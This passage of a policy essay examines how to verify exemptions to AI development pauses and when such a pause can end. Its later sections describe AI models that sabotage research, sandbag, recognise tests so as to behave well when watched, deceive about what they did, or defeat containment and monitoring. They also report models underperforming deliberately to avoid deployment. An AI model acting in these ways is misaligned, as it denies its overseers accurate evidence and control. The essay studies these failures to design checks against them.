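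The NIH also had to decide which projects the pause covered, and those decisions attracted more controversy than the exemptions. In 2016 its staff asked EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether that research fell under the pause. The NIH concluded that it did not, but required EcoHealth to stop and report if any of its hybrid viruses grew more than ten times as well as the original. In October 2021, the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported a result that should have triggered a review. EcoHealth disputed this. The NIH had relied on EcoHealth to notice, interpret and report the result.

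If an AI developer published only its exemptions, the register would omit projects it had classed as "not capability research", so the register should also include decisions that the pause does not apply to a project.

After the pause, the government sent the riskiest proposals to an expert panel at the Department of Health and Human Services but did not publish the panel's membership or reviews. The approval of two influenza projects became public only in 2019, when a journalist reported it.

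### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced its first such arrangement, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Punto Informatico, evaluators may not hold shares in Anthropic or take funding from it.

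Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers for other evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has started in that tier.

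These terms could support an audit of the 14-day rule. Staff with this level of access could probably find out when training ended and which teams used the model afterwards. But the terms exclude model architecture. Testing a new design for the next model is capability research, and an evaluator who isn't allowed to see designs could have trouble recognising it.

METR's earlier, separate study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research gives an idea of the workload. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, to answer a single question. Six people have 12 person-weeks in a waiting period, and they have other work to do.

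That study also showed the value of access to internal information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August risk report expressed less confidence than the public one that AI had not yet doubled the company's research speed. The private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

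The public had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. This would be less of a problem in an audit of an exemption, because an evaluator could report that it examined 150 jobs and disputed three without describing any of the research.

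OpenAI has given evaluators less access. In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six staff, ongoing | Internal systems, roughly as for the company's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may question |
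| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each, accompanied on site | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, on OpenAI's devices | 61-page private report; broad public summary; evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | Two reports; needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to use what employees say |
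| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Checkpoints and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms not reported |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment evaluations and safety case documents | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Goodfire, the fourth evaluator, will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi welcomes the work but points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack, the company's internal chat service, and can talk only to certain people. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. All three fired researchers see the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies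 signed in September.

Access at Anthropic also falls short of an ordinary employee's, and critics doubt that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established process. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and calls such reviews "sampling error dressed up as assurance". The arithmetic above supports his view for a full audit, though six people could still check the logs and examine the largest jobs. CNA reports that experts are also concerned that the companies choose their own evaluators.

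Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks it is too early to talk about verifying commitments to slow down, because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This objection applies fully to a claim that a model is safe, but much less to a claim that no capability team used a model before a given date, because the date at least is on record.

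Nobody has said that anyone checks whether the rule is kept. Tech Trenches observes that Amodei's essay does not mention anyone monitoring the 14-day waiting period, logging which jobs use the new model or publishing the log. Outsiders also did not see the original November date for the pre-training run that Anthropic says it delayed. METR may be able to check both the waiting period and the original date, but neither METR nor Anthropic had announced a check by the end of November. Since Anthropic describes the rule as an experiment, a published log from the first waiting period would be a useful result that takes little work to produce.

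### When rivals have to check one another

A developer that pauses alone mainly has to convince the public that it is keeping to the exemption. If several companies pause together, each also wants proof that the others are not using their exemptions to get ahead. Their agreement to pause may also be illegal in the United States.

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts treat price fixing and bare limits on output as illegal without examining their effects. They judge other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, and that a safety motive would be unlikely to make it legal.

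The firm cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. An AI company that defended a shared waiting period on safety grounds would be making an argument rather similar to the society's.

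Companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable face much less antitrust risk than companies that promise to slow down together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial. So rivals could more safely agree on common definitions of safety research, or common audit methods, than on the waiting period that makes the exemption necessary.

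Companies should also avoid showing one another their job logs, which would reveal their research plans and create a second antitrust problem. Alaga and Schuett propose a mutual auditor, a single organisation that evaluates several companies' models and has a contractual right to warn the others when one model fails. They think a third party could avoid some antitrust concerns. To check an exemption, the auditor could read each company's logs and tell the others only whether that company had complied. Alaga and Schuett also cite a survey of experts that found little support for developers scrutinising each other directly.

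Under this scheme, a developer whose model fails an evaluation must pause fine-tuning it (training it further), except to make it safer. The difficulty, as with other exemptions, is that the auditor would have to tell fine-tuning for safety from other fine-tuning.

Amodei has acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust rules. A statute imposing the waiting period would solve most of this problem, because companies obeying a law are not making an agreement with each other. American companies may also lobby together for such a law.

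States have no shared court or regulator and would have little trust in each other's auditors, so they would have to rely more on records from the chips themselves. These records show the size of a computing job much better than its purpose.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, running time, power use | Whether a large job took place, and roughly how large it was | What the job was for |
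| Traffic between chips | Whether the chips were training one model together or answering many separate requests | Reinforcement learning does both, for safety or for capability |
| Saved copies of a model's weights | Whether a declared training run really produced them, if an inspector repeats part of the run | Why the developer ran it |
| Training data and code | Most of what an inspector needs to judge purpose | Undisclosed work elsewhere; inspection also exposes the developer's secrets |

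The third row draws on a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are processing and inspectors check the copies against the developer's account of its training. This could expose a secret training run or a false report of a run's size. But training a model to be honest can use the same chips, program and amount of time as training it to write better code, and differ only in the data.

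An inspector would have to read that data to judge the purpose of the research, and neither the United States nor China is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its best laboratories. MIRI's draft treaty would require this, but only for training runs between its two limits. A more modest agreement could confine exempt research to a few declared sites, cap the computing power at each, and treat any use of a restricted model elsewhere as a violation. Capability research could still continue at those sites, but only up to the cap.

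### Signs that an exemption is being stretched

Auditors, trustees and outsiders can watch for warning signs without settling the purpose of every job:

- Exempt projects use more and more computing power but report few findings about safety.
- Teams register projects after the jobs have started, or often rewrite the stated purpose.
- Project names become broader, for example from "deception tests on the new model" to "evaluation".
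- Most of a safety project's results are scores on general ability.
- Data or code from exempt projects appears in the next training run soon after the waiting period ends.
- Researchers join a safety team for the wait and return to capability work the day it finishes.
- Reviewers approve nearly every application, or rule on most disputes after the work is complete.
- The company redacts more, replaces an evaluator, or stops publishing a figure that it used to publish.

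The last sign is the easiest for outsiders to see, and the fifth is the strongest evidence because files leave records. Most of the others can have innocent explanations. For instance, the use of exempt computing power will jump when researchers hurry to understand a serious new failure. Auditors can test that explanation by checking whether the new projects began after the failure was found and whether they study it.

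## Deciding when the pause can end

Auditors can confirm that a developer stayed within its exemption without learning whether the exempt research was any good. The quality of the research matters most when the developer wants to resume development, because it will usually claim that its safety researchers have found the model's problems and fixed them. If AI agents did much of the work, people have to judge research they did not do and may not fully understand.

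Exempted research can be worthwhile without showing that the pause can end. For example, a project that finds a serious new failure in the paused model has justified its exemption, but it has also given the developer a reason to stay paused.

### Experiments and arguments

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only have to check whether a number went up. The August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues was of this kind. In ordinary science, people ask whether an experiment was well designed and the explanation fits the data. Conceptual research, as Carlsmith calls it, rests on argument because no experiment or proof can settle the question before someone has to act on the answer. His examples include philosophy, forecasting and, within alignment, identifying new threats and criticising plans for systems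 that do not exist yet.

Whether work counts as conceptual research depends on how people can check it, not on how much thought it took. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

He is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research. People have a good record of judging experimental science, and experiments on AI models are quick and often cheap. He is more worried about conceptual research, where experts can disagree for generations.

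A developer that wants to end a pause needs both empirical and conceptual research. It can test by experiment whether a fix reduces deception on a set of benchmarks, but it has to rely largely on argument to decide whether those benchmarks cover the ways the model could be dangerous. Carlsmith accepts that even the case for trusting an automated researcher is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine varied evidence into one judgement of risk. The final step in ending a pause is therefore conceptual, and people are worst at judging conceptual work.

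Mistakes in that step are also more serious. If a flawed idea spoils a capability experiment, the training run fails and the team tries again, but a flaw in a safety argument may be discovered only after the model has done harm. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that capability research can fall back on objective measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty.

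### Honest mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that an agent with no hidden aims can still mislead its developer. Carlsmith's examples are sycophancy, where the work appeals to reviewers' biases; reward hacking; and work that reviewers don't know how to judge.

Bowkis and colleagues count an agent as scheming only if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. By that definition, an agent that occasionally cheats to raise a score is not scheming. A developer could therefore show that its agents were not scheming and still get wrong results from them.

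The familiar way to check experimental work is for someone other than the agent to repeat the experiment on a fresh copy of the model, use tests the agent never saw, and ask how many methods the agent tried before one worked.

Arguments need a different check. Carlsmith suggests putting deliberate mistakes into conceptual work, choosing reviewers who cannot spot them unaided, and measuring whether AI assistance helps. The AI might break the argument into smaller steps, or two AIs might debate it in front of the reviewer. Planted mistakes also allow a rough estimate of what the reviewers have missed:

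errors remaining = real errors found × (1 − c) ÷ c

Here c is the share of planted errors that the reviewers caught. If they caught 60% of the planted errors and found 30 real ones, about 20 real errors probably remain. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Real errors that survived the agent's own checks are likely to be harder to spot, so 20 is probably too low.

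AI assistance may not be enough when reviewers know too little. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could judge a new result in string theory, even if the task were split into many small parts. He is more hopeful about AI research at the level of the best human experts than about research far beyond them.

Implicit Assumptions' *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that if handing research to AI goes well at first, people who already miss errors in what models write may check less carefully. A developer can detect this by planting errors at the same rate throughout the pause and watching for a fall in the share that people catch.

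### Sabotage

A model with a hidden goal might falsify results so that the pause ends, or so that the next model shares its goal. It could also deliberately withhold good research, which researchers call sandbagging. Checks for honest mistakes may miss both. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer whose code review catches ordinary bugs but not bugs an employee has hidden on purpose. The employer also needs some reason to think the employee is honest.

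He therefore separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. For an AI, evidence about the process includes how the model behaves across many situations and what interpretability reveals about its reasons. Developers rely on this evidence more as the work gets harder to judge directly, but a scheming model can distort this evidence by behaving well whenever it expects to be watched.

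Several checks apply to sabotage in particular:

- People, or a model from another developer, should rerun the most important experiments from the raw data on machines that the agents never controlled.
- The developer can instruct a model to sabotage some projects as subtly as it can, then count how many of them the reviewers catch. The result holds only for saboteurs about as able as that model.
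- To look for sandbagging, researchers can train a copy of the model on a few examples of excellent work. A sudden large improvement would suggest that the model could have done better all along.

Carlsmith sees three ways to get useful research from AI models despite the risk of scheming. Scheming may not arise in the models developers use, developers may detect and prevent it, or they may get safe, expert-level research even from models that scheme. He calls the last option quite scary and thinks it would require a strong ability to judge the research itself. A developer that cannot rule out scheming should therefore base its decision to resume on results people can reproduce, and give little weight to the models' arguments.

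### Tests that the model recognises

Behavioural tests are the usual evidence about a model's process, but they can fail when the model recognises that it is being tested. Testers of GPT-6 Astra found that it often recognised their tests, and they could not say whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Rodriguez gives this account second-hand and does not name the testers.

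Recognising a test does not make a model misaligned. An honest model may notice the test and behave as it always does. The difficulty is that a clean result then proves less, and a simple calculation shows how much less. Let p be the chance, before testing, that the model is dangerously misaligned, and m the chance that a misaligned model would pass. If an aligned model always passes, then

chance of misalignment after a pass = (p × m) ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

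Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned before testing. If the tests expose 95% of misaligned models, a misaligned model has a 5% chance of passing, and a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.6%. Now suppose there is an even chance that a misaligned model recognizes all the tests as tests and behaves well. Its chance of passing then rises to 52.5%, and a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 5.5%.

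Adding more tests may not help if a misaligned model recognises the same kind of test every time, for example because a simulated company never looks quite real. If it would misbehave only in that kind of situation, it could pass a thousand tests. More tests would help if recognition were random. If the model recognised each test at random half the time, and gave itself away in 90% of the others, ten tests would catch it 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.55¹⁰).

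Failing an alignment test is stronger evidence than passing one, because a model that is trying to look safe has no reason to fail. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission. On capability tests, a low score is the suspicious result. Rodriguez reports that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly when they worked out that a high score would stop their deployment.

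Situations from real use are harder for a model to dismiss as tests. Before OpenAI restored limited internal access to its long-task model in July, it replayed a small set of real internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. OpenAI says that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity. The replay provides good evidence about failures that had already happened but little evidence about new ones, and OpenAI graded the severity itself.

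### Four rules for ending a pause

The rules differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be.

| Rule | Example | Who decides | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Anthropic's 14-day rule | The calendar | Work resumes |
| Developer's own satisfaction | Anthropic's January review | The developer's leaders | They choose |
| Safety case | OpenAI's September guidelines | Senior staff, each with a veto | Work stays paused if any of them uses the veto |
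| Release by an outside body | Required pausing, as Alaga and Schuett describe it | A regulator, on an auditor's advice | Work stays paused |

**A fixed date** is easy to check and hard to dispute. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a version in which the developer gives an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a set number of days afterwards, staff could use that version of the model only for safety testing. The filing would stop a company from backdating the start of the wait or swapping in a different model. The period would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, partly because problems in more capable models, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to surface. The auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency.

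A fixed end date for the pause does not depend on what researchers have learned. It works best as the earliest date the pause can end, which gives researchers time to look for problems, but reaching that date does not imply that they found none.

**The developer's own satisfaction** is the test Anthropic will apply to its six-week delay in January. Its staff know the work best and can react quickly to bad news. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. A similar worry applies to the company's wider safety policy, which in February replaced fixed levels of safeguards with a requirement to make a strong argument that a model is safe. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, comments that a company that only has to convince itself can always do so if the matter is important enough to it. Publishing the conditions before the review would partly answer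 this objection, because outsiders could see whether the company had changed them.

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to older safety-critical industries. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was probably impossible to guarantee an AI system's safety mathematically, but that a good safety case would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

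On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". A Chinese news summary by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. The documents cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another employee then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the company pauses the affected training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November a model needed one safety review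 to move from research to internal use and another before release.

A developer could write such a case for ending a waiting period. Its main claim might be that capability researchers can use a certain model, with certain tools, without serious danger of losing control of it. Suppose the estimated chances are 10% that the model attempts something dangerous within a year, 5% that containment fails, and 10% that monitoring misses the attempt. If the three are independent, the risk is 0.05%. If any model able to break containment could also evade the monitor, the monitor doesn't reduce the risk, which is then 0.5%. Reviewers should therefore spend much of their time checking whether one cause could defeat several safeguards at once.

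thezvi would welcome OpenAI's full list but does not think it adds up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He worries about lists of known risks, which leave out whatever nobody thought of. The reviewers with vetoes also all work for OpenAI.

**Release by an outside body** is the strictest rule in the 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing. Alaga and Schuett propose that developers resume only when their models reach set safety thresholds, possibly stricter than the danger thresholds that triggered the pause. A model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than those it failed. One reason for stricter thresholds is that a developer could otherwise train the model until it scored just below the danger threshold, then resume.

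Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the purely voluntary version, each developer decides for itself when to resume, and rivals will probably want to resume before the company whose model prompted the pause does. In the other three, the participating developers decide together, an auditor decides for all of them, or a regulator decides based on an auditor's recommendation. Alaga and Schuett do not say where to set the thresholds, and they expect whoever decides to need discretion.

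Amodei's proposal gives the outside agency less power. It could only extend the legal wait, so work would resume unless the agency acted in time. An agency with too few experts would probably let most waits expire under this rule, whereas under Alaga and Schuett's legal version it would delay everyone. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, so a slow government would prolong the ban.

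Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Brivael Le Pogam's objection that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, also fears that large companies would write the rules to keep smaller ones out. Publishing the auditor's recommendation alongside the regulator's decision would make political interference easier to see but would not prevent it.

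An outside body also needs a measure it can check. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November relies partly on perplexity to set its thresholds, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the published figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such figures are hard to compare between developers.

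### Ending too early

Competition pressures developers to end a pause before the research is finished. The pressure grows as AI does more of the work, so a pause is hardest to maintain at the stage of development when its supporters most want one. Rodriguez explains that a company that stops for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all of the rival's research, a one-month pause might set the company back by several months of progress. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

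ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies delayed releasing new models by an extra six months, the gap between them and Chinese developers might hardly change, because those developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. This is a reason to worry less about foreign rivals, but it does not help a company whose domestic rival is using its own unreleased models for research.

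A developer under pressure may also claim more than a short pause could have achieved. If Lifland is right that the research needs many years, no company can honestly end a pause of a few weeks by saying that it has solved alignment. It can only claim that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use, and it will need a new claim for the next model.

### A pause in name only

The opposite failure is an exemption that grows until it covers most of the developer's research. Under the formula for leaked capability progress, a developer with 30% of its effort exempt, a twofold speed-up and spillover of 0.2 gains 0.12 months of capability progress every month. If after a year the exempt share has reached 60% and spillover 0.5, it gains 0.6 months every month. A developer that had never paused and spent 90% of its effort on capability would gain 1.8. The nominally paused developer would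 have gone from 7% of that rate to a third of it without announcing any change.

If a company never formally ended its pause, few people inside it would have reason to complain. The company would get credit for restraint, and its safety researchers would keep priority access to computing power. It may also escape scrutiny, because it has to write a safety case only if it formally resumes. A rule could prevent this by treating the pause as over, and applying the conditions for resuming, once exempt work uses more than a stated share of the company's research computing power.

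Even a long exemption is probably worth extending if researchers keep finding serious failures in the paused model and testing fixes for them. If they find little new while using more and more computing power, the developer should either make its case for resuming development or reduce the exemption.

### Records to ask for

Anyone judging a claim that a pause has done its work should ask for:

1. The conditions for ending the pause, the date when the developer wrote them, and every later change.
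2. A list of the failures known at the start and those found since, with what researchers did about each and how the model behaves now.
3. The number of fixes that researchers tried for each failure, to allow for lucky results.
4. The share of planted errors, and of deliberately sabotaged projects, that reviewers caught.
5. How often the model recognised a test, and whether it behaved differently when it did.
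6. The main results that someone independent reproduced, and those that nobody could.
7. The dissent, the reply to it, and the name of the person who made the final decision.
8. Every dataset that the paused model wrote, and every training task that it graded, for use in another model. OpenAI's guidelines call for this kind of tracing so that a company can undo the effects of a misaligned model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.
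9. The findings that would restart the pause, and who could order it.

A developer could publish most of these as counts, dates and short descriptions without revealing its methods. OpenAI should already have several of them if it follows its own guidelines. Those guidelines also require tamper-proof records of what its agents do and enough access for auditors to check the safety case. Before the January review, Anthropic could publish its conditions for starting the delayed training run, while it still does not know whether it will meet them.
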